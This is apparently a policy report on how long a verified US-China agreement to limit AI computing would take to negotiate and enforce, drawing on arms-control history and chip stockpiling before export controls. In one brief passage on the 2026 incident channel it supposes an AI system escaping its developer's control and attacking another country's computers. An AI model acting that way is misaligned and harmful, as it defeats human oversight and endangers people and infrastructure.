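Guest started from five groups of past agreements. He found the mean time for each group and gave each a weight.

| Group | Period measured | Weight | Mean years | Weight × years |
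|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | Start of formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Richer NPT members' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | Joining the NPT to the safeguards agreement's entry into force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
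| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to 4.54, so the weighted average is about 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for about 41% of the total. Without them, the average would be about 3.3 years, since the other four groups contribute 2.66 years and have 80% of the weight (2.66 ÷ 0.8).

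One reason to keep the safeguards agreements is that they are the only group made up entirely of inspection arrangements. But Guest counts their time from the day a country joined the NPT, whereas he stops counting at signature for the other groups. For the length of the talks alone, 3.3 years is the better estimate from his data. The 9.4-year figure is more useful for the next stage, because it shows how slowly governments can agree on inspections after joining a treaty.

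The five groups also overlap. SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles, appears in at least two of them, and the fifth group is a subset of the fourth. Guest acknowledges that this overlap makes the data look less varied than they are.

A bigger limitation is that the table includes only agreements that succeeded. Guest looked for figures on how many proposed agreements governments conclude but found none, so he estimated the odds himself. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%. That figure assumes that leaders and the public in both countries are already alarmed, and that at least ten specialists are working mainly on getting an agreement. The chance of an agreement is lower without those conditions.

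### The moment that starts the clock

Guest counts his four years from what he calls a "risk awareness moment", rather than from the start of negotiations. This is when people in a relevant group become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. The group might be policy elites (senior officials and their advisers) or the general public. Guest thought his agreement was 90% likely to require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60% likely to require one among the public in at least one of them.

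One alarmed government might be enough, because it could offer the other government concessions on unrelated issues in return for joining. Guest was also around 70% confident that if American policy elites became this alarmed, their Chinese counterparts would too within a year.

An accident, an influential speech or a gradual change of opinion could bring on such a moment. This makes the idea flexible, but the moment is hard to date, and two observers could easily disagree about whether it had come.

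Guest then adjusted the 4.5 years, mainly by shortening it because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the leaders who made the older agreements. He also took off some time because language models might help negotiators find compromises, and a little more because researchers could prepare the ground in advance. He saw reasons for a longer estimate too, because he thought limits on AI would be somewhat harder to verify than many nuclear limits, and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Counting from the moment of alarm, rather than from the start of formal talks, also adds a few months.

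Together, these adjustments take only half a year off the average. If the historical starting point is 3.3 years instead, they add time overall, because Guest's estimate is four years.

Four years still looks optimistic given how long it took to negotiate treaties that needed a new kind of inspection. Talks on the INF Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted 7.7 years on average, close to the top of Guest's interval. A compute agreement would need inspections at least as novel, so its negotiators would have to work about twice as fast to finish in four years.

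Guest expected little delay after signature. He gave a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. He reasoned that frightened governments would start complying immediately, perhaps even during the talks, and would already have settled the details of verification by the time they signed.

The forecast is weakest in counting informal compliance as success, because neither government could confirm it without inspectors, and in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by cheating. Guest thought two more months of work on the question might move his 70% estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%. He wrote that if he was wrong, it would probably be because the countries did not trust each other enough to act without rigorous verification, which would take time to set up. He had not studied how long that took in the past.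 The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to get from signature to entry into force.

### The Bristol forecast, three years on

Guest left open whether an agreement would come soon enough to be useful. A report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre addressed that question later the same year. Its author first expected the talks to take only one to two years after a risk awareness moment, especially if governments agreed in principle and worked out the details afterwards. The author then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research. The shorter figure is an intuition, and the report does not provide an independent estimate.

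The Bristol report's more original forecast is of when the "risk awareness moment" would occur, which is the starting point for estimating the time to an agreement. The author gave a 44% chance that this moment was already under way among American policy elites in 2023, and a chance slightly above 50% for China. The author also considered that the moment might still be two or three years away, and gave a 60% chance of one by 2026 (interval 48% to 72%). The likely signs were much more capable models, incidents in which AI systems caused harm or deceived people, senior legislators who took extinction seriously, and influential figures calling for urgent measures such as a moratorium.

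Several of these signs have appeared. Models have become far more capable. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to control the pace of automated AI research, and that September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between the American and Chinese presidents.

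But Guest's definition depends on whether drastic measures have become possible, and for the US government they have not. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at that summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He is therefore unlikely to accept a cap on training runs and foreign inspectors to check it.

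The evidence on China is thinner. President Xi called for cooperation on AI safety in November, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But China gives up little by calling for cooperation, and the call doesn't show that Xi would open Chinese data centres to inspection.

With less than a month of 2026 left, alarm has spread widely among the people who build AI, but the Bristol forecast looks wrong about the people who would have to negotiate. Nobody knows, therefore, what date to count the four years from.

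### Adding the other stages

Besides negotiation, the full timetable has to include entry into force and the development of verification tools, which are needed because signing an agreement doesn't give either side a way to check the other. The total time depends heavily on when engineers start work on those tools.

The calculation below uses Guest's four years for the talks and six months for entry into force. For hardware, it uses Aarne and colleagues' estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for chip companies to develop on-chip mechanisms and for those mechanisms to spread.

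| Approach | Calculation | Years | If the clock started in December 2026 | Years if talks take 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 4 + 0.5 | 4.5 | Mid-2031 | 2.5 to 8.5 |
| Hardware built during the talks | The longer of 4.5 and 5.5 to 8 | 5.5 to 8 | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | 5.5 to 8.5 |
| Hardware begun at signature | 4 + 5.5 to 8 | 9.5 to 12 | Mid-2036 to end of 2038 | 7.5 to 16 |

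Under New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first inspections came two months after entry into force. A similar wait would keep the total for inspectors alone just under five years. The Bristol paper allows six to twelve months for oversight to start working in practice, which would raise the total to between 5 and 5.5 years.

These totals rest on several assumptions:

- Both governments become alarmed enough to negotiate at the start of the period, and the talks succeed.
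- Ratification takes six months. If it took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors alone would need more than eight years.
- The inspectorate recruits and trains its staff before the agreement enters into force.
- Chip companies start developing the mechanisms on the date shown, and both governments accept the result.
- The agreement relies on features inside the chips. Devices outside the chips might be ready sooner.

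Faster diplomacy would help some approaches much more than others. If governments relied on inspectors alone, each year saved in the talks would bring the first inspection a year closer. If they required on-chip mechanisms, and engineers started work at the same time as the diplomats, cutting the talks from four years to two would save no time, because the chips would still take at least 5.5 years.

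Waiting until signature to start on the hardware adds a delay of four years. It could also mean that the suppliers lose their influence over chip design, which Ansari thinks might fade between about 2032 and 2036. Chips from the slowest approach would become widespread only from mid-2036.

An agreement that relied only on inspectors would be the quickest to reach but would control less, because inspectors could not confirm that an ordinary working data centre had stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

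### US-China talks in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their May summit in Beijing was mainly about trade, Taiwan and the conflict in Iran. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the discussion of AI as light. Neither government mentioned the competition over technology in its official summary. The two sides talked about guardrails for AI but, as Stan reports, signed nothing.

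The September meeting in Washington produced more. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the countries to exchange views on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The announcement therefore referred to AI in general, whereas Scher and colleagues use the term for AI that surpasses humans.

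The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

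The channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, a quick warning might keep that country from thinking the attack was deliberate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

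On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second commitment is narrower, since a drone that chose its own target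 in a minor skirmish might break the first but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

Two wider initiatives came out the same month. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

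On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments could probably write a general framework in that time, but a verified limit on computing would likely take longer. Even New START, which built on an earlier treaty, took almost a year to negotiate.

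None of these steps limits AI computing or lets one government monitor another's chips. Guterres's framework could eventually include such rules, but governments have not written it yet. The only American measure that November to deal directly with computing was the export rule on rented chips, which Washington adopted alone in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

The American government also opposes the kind of institution that a compute agreement would need. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. A bilateral deal in which each country inspected the other might avoid that objection, but a deal that relied on an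 independent inspectorate would not.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant cited in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two sides may want to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. AI and chip controls are among the contentious subjects.

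### The pace of AI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months after December 2026. Even if serious negotiations started at once, inspectors would arrive more than three years after OpenAI's target date under the quickest approach.

AI companies already hand over a growing share of their research to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's date.

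A straight line is only a rough guide, because some work is much harder to automate than the rest. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The last few kinds of task could delay full automation for years, but AI can speed up research considerably without doing all of it.

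The Bristol author, unlike Guest, estimated how long an agreement would remain worth having. The report defines "transformative" AI as software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. The author gave a 60% to 80% chance that societies would become irreversibly dependent on increasingly capable AI about two years before that point. In that case, inspectors who started work in mid-2031 would be in time only if transformative AI arrived after mid-2033. In 2023 the author gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time.

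Delay would also make the limit harder to agree on. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 1,400 over 4.5 years. If the trend continued, which would require enormous investment, the largest runs would reach about 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP by mid-2031, about 18,000 times a limit of 10^26. Companies would by then have built products and data centres on a scale that would be useless under the limit, so they would have more reason to lobby against it.

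There would be more hardware to inspect as well. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued for 4.5 years, the quarterly additions would be 64 times as large as they are now. An inspectorate budget based on the data centres of 2026 would then be far too small.

### Would fear speed things up?

People who expect quick talks usually reply that the older treaties aren't a fair comparison, because governments facing a catastrophe would move much faster. The partial test ban gives this some support, since negotiators finished it in ten days of talks after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Trump and Xi can also act quickly when they want to. They agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel within about four months of a summit that had produced nothing on AI.

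But both examples left out the terms that are difficult to negotiate. The test ban had no inspections, and the incident channel doesn't require either country to give up anything. Frightened governments might quickly promise to pause large training runs, then argue for years about how to check compliance.

Guest himself acknowledged that frightened governments might delay committing themselves while they learned which measures would reduce the risk. For example, a government might hesitate to accept a limit of 10^26 FLOP if its advisers disagreed about whether the danger came from large training runs or from better algorithms on existing chips. Better research before the talks would reduce this kind of delay.

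What governments fear also matters. Leaders have a reason to restrain AI together if they fear the technology itself, but a reason to stay ahead if they mainly fear each other's AI. Bessent has argued that a technological lead is the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A serious AI incident could strengthen either fear, depending largely on whom people blamed for it.

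One side's advantage can delay talks even when both sides are worried. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement, since it hosts many of the leading companies and could regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes, and concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. The objection about weights applies most strongly to checks on training. Inspectors who only counted chips would not need to see weights, and some methods now in development would also keep them hidden.

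In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks national interests stand in the way of an agreement, and disputes that governments face a coordination problem that a clever enough agreement could solve. If he is right, better verification tools and more skilful diplomats would not start the talks, though a change in what the American or Chinese government wanted might. Events could bring about such a change, but an average of past negotiations cannot predict when.

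The good relationship between Trump and Xi may not last long enough to help. In Shenzhen, Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029. Four years of talks starting in December 2026 would finish nearly two years into the next presidency, and the new president would have to persuade the Senate or Congress to approve the agreement.

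## What happened when past limits were expected in advance

If a limit on AI computing takes years to negotiate, buyers will have years to acquire chips before it applies. Companies and governments have had time to prepare for limits before, including those on refrigerant gases and missile silos. Some rushed to build up before the limit applied, while others were carrying out plans they already had.

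### What counts as stockpiling

Stockpiling means only the extra purchases a buyer makes because it expects a limit. Suppose a company needs 5,000 more AI chips this year for its growing business but buys 15,000 because it expects a treaty. It has stockpiled 10,000 chips. Nobody can observe what the company would have bought if it had not expected a treaty, so analysts have to estimate it from earlier purchases or from buyers who faced no limit.

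A hidden stock is one its owner conceals from inspectors, like the cylinders missing from Syria's chemical weapons declaration. The owner may have acquired it long before anyone proposed a limit, and a company can stockpile openly.

A company that expects a limit might buy machines for making chips instead of the chips themselves. Unlike a stockpile, a factory can keep producing more chips unless the limit also covers production.

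### Refrigerant gases before the European quotas

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are powerful greenhouse gases used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners. In April 2014 the European Union adopted a regulation to cut HFC sales by 79% by 2030, using quotas that started in January 2015. Importers therefore had more than eight months to bring in gas without a quota.

Companies imported 122,781 tonnes of fluorinated greenhouse gases in bulk in 2014, just over 90% more than the year before, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). Imports had been falling since 2010. Part of the jump may reflect better reporting, because some companies learned from the new rules that they had to declare their imports. But the agency thinks stockpiling accounts for much of it. Companies new to the market had a particular reason to import early, since they would receive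 only small quotas.

The agency also measures HFC sales by their warming effect. Sales in 2014 were equivalent to 272 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, up 61% from about 169 million in 2013. The increase of about 103 million tonnes equals roughly seven months of sales at the 2013 rate.

The quota did not apply to gas that a company had placed on the European market before 2015, so distributors could sell this stock later. The International Institute of Refrigeration reported that the stock was thought to explain why prices had not risen as experts predicted. Prices rose sharply only in 2017, ahead of a cut that took supply 37% below the baseline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Doors Wide Open*.

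Companies stockpiled again in 2017, and smugglers met some of the demand. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates that illegal bulk imports reached as much as 16.3 million tonnes in 2018, or more than 16% of the quota. This implies a 2018 quota of about 100 million tonnes, roughly equal to the extra sales in 2014.

The stock weakened the regulation in its early years but did not stop it from working. In 2022, legal HFC sales were 3% below the permitted maximum, according to European Environment Agency figures in Newpages' *European F gas phase down remains on track*. These figures exclude illegal imports.

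### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

Governments can rush nuclear tests before an expected limit, just as companies rush purchases, although a test produces knowledge instead of hardware. By late 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union looked increasingly likely to suspend testing. The American weapons laboratories responded by seeking approval for an unprecedented number of tests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*. President Eisenhower did not want to endanger the disarmament talks, so he withheld approval for the final series until late August 1958.

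The laboratories then carried out 37 tests between 12 September and 30 October, or about three every four days. *Operation Hardtack II, 1958* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982) lists 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments, which checked whether accidental damage could set off a nuclear explosion. On the last night, bad weather delayed one more test, with the device already hanging from a balloon over Nevada. The crew lowered and disarmed it shortly after the moratorium began at midnight. The Soviet Union did not finish in time and tested on 1 and 3 November.

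The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than in its three previous record years combined. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes this partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to the growing momentum of the arms race. The moratorium clearly affected the timing, since nearly half of the year's tests took place in the seven weeks before the deadline.

The moratorium went ahead despite the rush of tests in 1958, and it lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The rush made the pause easier to bear. According to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the 1958 tests gave weapons scientists enough data to keep them busy for at least a year or two. Neither government could take away what the other's scientists had learned, and the moratorium, largely a gentlemen's agreement, had no rule about that knowledge.

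Both countries also remained able to test during the pause. The United States dug new tunnels and tried to stay ready to resume full-scale testing within 90 days. When the Soviet Union resumed, it carried out 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, a pace that suggests long preparation. Their combined yield exceeded that of all earlier test series by every country. The United States followed with a record 96 tests in 1962, when a permanent ban on atmospheric tests was again in prospect. The partial test ban was still agreed in 1963.

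### Missile silos before SALT I

The SALT I talks on long-range missiles at first seem to show the same kind of rush. In July 1970, newspapers reported that American intelligence had found more launchers for the Soviet SS-9, a very large missile, since the talks opened in Vienna that April (*Russian Missiles*, The Press, 1970). The following spring, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that Soviet construction had appeared to slow over the winter, but that a new type of silo had then been discovered. *Missile parity fears*, a newspaper report of his remarks, quotes him as calling the work "clearly planned months ago".

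Such a plan is consistent with a rush to beat the freeze, but also with an ordinary military programme. The Nixon administration also had a reason to emphasise the danger, because it was citing the SS-9 in its requests for missile defence funding. According to a declassified American document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union no longer seemed to be starting new groups of silos for another missile, the SS-11. A country trying to start as many launchers as possible before a freeze would probably have continued.

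Later evidence also suggests that the Soviet Union mostly built what it had already planned. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, written after the agreement, judged that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "run their course". The Congressional Research Service concludes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to significantly change its planned nuclear forces.

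The negotiators dealt with existing launchers by counting them. The 1972 agreement barred both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July that year, but let them finish those already under construction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The CIA estimated that 1,527 Soviet launchers were operational that October. If both counts cover the same silos, about 91 Soviet silos, or 6% of the total, were still unfinished.

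The agreement counted submarine launchers that were operational or under construction on the day it was signed. A country could add more, up to an agreed level, only by dismantling older launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

The weapons that the freeze left out weakened it much more than unfinished silos did. The freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. A country that replaced one warhead with three on each of 1,054 missiles would gain 2,108 warheads without building any new silos.

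### The treaty on fissile material

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for talks on a treaty to end its production for weapons. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon secured agreement on a mandate for the talks at the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus. The talks had still not begun 25 years later, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *No clear path forward for Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2020).

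Shannon's mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that states already had. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the main debate during his consultations. The Strategic Vision Institute's *Pakistan's commitment towards non-proliferation and thrust for fissile material treaty (FMT)* points out that some of the major nuclear powers had already announced that they had stopped production, while keeping enough material for thousands of weapons. A ban on new production would therefore have little effect on them.

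Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent. In June 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, said his country would not negotiate a ban on future production "without addressing existing stockpiles", because India had more material (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014)). He also objected that the main nuclear suppliers had lifted trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan.

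A country that is behind might block such a ban to gain time to catch up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one state has material for 100 bombs and adds enough for five more a year, while its rival has material for 60 and adds enough for ten. The rival would catch up in eight years, but a ban that took effect today would fix the gap at 40 bombs.

This doesn't show that Pakistan made fissile material because it expected a treaty. *Revisiting the FMCT*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, says officials want to narrow the gap with India, which would be a reason to keep producing whether or not anyone proposed a ban. India and the older nuclear powers also built up their stocks mainly for their weapons programmes.

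The dispute over stocks has helped to block the talks, but governments also disagreed about verification and which materials to include. Pakistan agreed in 1998 to begin negotiations, and told the conference in 2005 that its position had not changed, according to UN Geneva (2005). The United States stopped supporting Shannon's mandate for several years, then resumed its support in 2009, according to Dawn's *Pakistan unlikely to drop opposition to FMCT talks*. The conference adopted a programme of work that year but still did not start negotiating.

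Leaving the question open has not satisfied both sides. In February 2016 the United States proposed a mandate that would have allowed negotiators to discuss existing stocks. The Arms Control Association reports that Pakistan, China and Russia blocked it, and that Pakistan wanted the mandate to say explicitly that the talks would consider stocks.

A draft described in NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* offers a partial solution. Each state would declare any fissile material beyond its military needs and let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor it. But each state would decide how much its military needed, so India could keep the material that most worries Pakistan.

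### Memory and chipmaking tools before the export controls

China has had several chances to buy ahead of American export controls, because the United States introduced them in stages and its allies followed months later. The best figures are for chipmaking tools and memory chips. Advance purchases of finished AI chips are harder to assess because smugglers kept bringing the chips into China after the controls began.

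China imported almost $40 billion worth of chipmaking machines in 2023, 14% more than in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Buys Near-Record $40 Billion of Chip Gear to Beat US Curbs* (2024). Only $18 billion of that came in the first seven months, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*, which leaves about $22 billion for the rest of the year. Monthly imports therefore rose from an average of about $2.6 billion in the first seven months to about $4.4 billion in the last five.

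Chinese buyers appear to have stocked up before the main Dutch controls took hold. The Netherlands began requiring licences in September 2023, but the main restrictions on deliveries started in January 2024. In December 2023, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion, almost eleven times as much as a year earlier, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Chinese imports of chipmaking tools rose 44% in the first seven months of 2024, while chipmakers' investment worldwide fell in the first half of the year.

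China would have bought many of these machines even without the coming restrictions. It had wanted its own chip industry for years, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The restrictions explain when China bought the machines better than how many it bought.

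The evidence of stockpiling is much stronger for high-bandwidth memory. The United States signalled for about nine months that controls were coming, announced them on 2 December 2024, and required full compliance from 31 December. Between those two dates, Samsung alone sent China seven million stacks of memory, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Huawei made about 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, and each needs eight stacks, so it used about 5.2 million stacks on them that year. Samsung's shipments were therefore enough for about 16 months of production at that rate.

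Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, whereas Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million stacks to it. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. This breached controls already in force, so it was evasion rather than advance stockpiling.

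The American rule restricted new sales but did not cover memory that China had already bought. Huawei used much of that stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. The stock delayed the full effect of the controls by up to two years and gave Huawei time to adapt. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be enough for no more than 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Huawei has since switched to slower memory for about half of the chips it makes this year.

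Stocks of chipmaking machines could matter for longer. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, bought years' worth of them in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which did not happen. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that CXMT has enough equipment to produce high-bandwidth memory without difficulty through 2026 or 2027.

AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice of new controls as possible, even if that means less agreement with allies. It also recommends that the Netherlands stop servicing the lithography machines ASML has already sold to China. No government can take these machines back, but they would become less reliable without maintenance, so a servicing ban could reduce their value.

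### Why some stocks did more damage

The damage from these stockpiles depended largely on how long the items lasted, whether they could be reused, and whether the other side could find them.

| Item | How long it stays useful | Does use consume it? | Can outsiders find it? | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs | Years | Yes, as equipment leaks and needs refilling | Hard after sale | Delayed the shortage |
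| Nuclear test data | Years, but new designs need new tests | No | No | Made a pause easier to bear |
| Missile silos | Decades | No | Yes, by satellite | Little, because the freeze counted them |
| Fissile material | Thousands of years or more | Not while it sits in weapons or storage | Hard | Helped to block talks |
| High-bandwidth memory | Until newer chips need a different type | Yes, each stack goes into one chip | Hard | Delayed the shortage |
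| Chipmaking tools | Many years | No | Usually, in large factories | Keep adding to supply |

A stock that people use up can only postpone a shortage. If HFC demand had stayed at its 2013 level of 169 million tonnes while the quota was about 100 million, buyers would have been about 69 million tonnes short each year. The extra 103 million tonnes from 2014 would have covered that gap for about a year and a half. Weapons material does not run out this way, because a country can keep a bomb for decades without consuming the plutonium inside it.

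Silos also last for decades, but each superpower could count the other's from space, so negotiators could include existing silos in the limit. Fissile material is compact and easy to shield. Inspectors would also struggle to work out how much a country had produced decades earlier, so even an honest declaration would be hard to check.

The balance between rivals also matters. The United States accepted fewer silos than the Soviet Union partly because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Pakistan sees no comparable advantage of its own to offset India's larger stock of fissile material. Both superpowers hurried their nuclear tests in 1958, which may be one reason the extra data from those tests did not stop them from pausing testing.

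AI chips don't closely resemble any of these items. Computing doesn't use them up the way cooling systems use up gas, but they lose value much faster than plutonium as better chips appear. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would also find chips much more easily in large data centres than in small ones.

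## Whether stockpiled chips could defeat a compute regime

AI chips are harder to find than missile silos and go out of date much faster than plutonium, so no past stockpile shows directly what a stock of chips would do to a limit on AI computing. The pessimistic argument has five premises:

1. Talks on a limit last for years, and everyone can see them coming.
2. Companies and governments that expect a limit buy chips early.
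3. Owners can store or hide the chips.
4. The chips stay useful until the limit applies and for some time afterwards.
5. The regime cannot reach chips that suppliers sold before it began.

If all five hold, anyone who wants to break the limit will already own the hardware when it takes effect.

Parts of this argument come from people who favour controls. Shavit wanted inspectors to be sure that a country had no "secret stockpiles" of chips. Scher and colleagues think delay lets hardware spread and makes it harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and concludes that the last is the most likely to become impossible. None of these writers thinks existing chips make a regime pointless.

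The talks would probably be long. Treaties that needed a new kind of inspection took six to nine years to negotiate, and Guest forecasts four years for an AI agreement. The talks would also be hard to keep secret, since newspapers covered all three of the 2026 meetings at which Trump and Xi discussed AI. Four years is therefore a reasonable guess at how much warning chip buyers would have.

### How much hardware there would be

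In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which suggests about 39 million by the end of 2026. Chip sales suggest a similar total. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents during the year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped another 2 million, as Google TPUs, in the third quarter alone.

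If the stock doubles every *d* months and talks last *T* months, the stock grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for the capacity sold each quarter, but total capacity in use, which grows 2.6-fold a year, has almost the same doubling time. Over four years of talks, the stock would grow about 40-fold (2^(48/9)), to roughly 1.6 billion H100-equivalents.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January Epoch AI estimated it at seven months, which would mean 116-fold growth over four years. A doubling time of 12 months would mean 16-fold growth. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

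Electricity might also slow the growth. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases 1.6-fold each year, or about 6.6-fold over four years. A 40-fold increase in computing would then need about six times as much power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts. Adding that much power would be difficult but plausible. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI.

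At any of these growth rates, most of the chips that a regime would have to control in four years do not exist yet. If the stock doubled every nine months, today's chips would make up only 2.5% of it by then. Suppliers would have sold 60% of the stock during the last year of the talks and 84% during the last two.

### Would buyers hoard?

Most of that growth would not be stockpiling, because companies would buy the chips anyway to serve customers and train models. But a regime has to find those chips too. The pessimistic argument therefore depends less on the premise about early buying than it seems to, because ordinary growth would leave a huge untracked stock even if nobody expected a limit.

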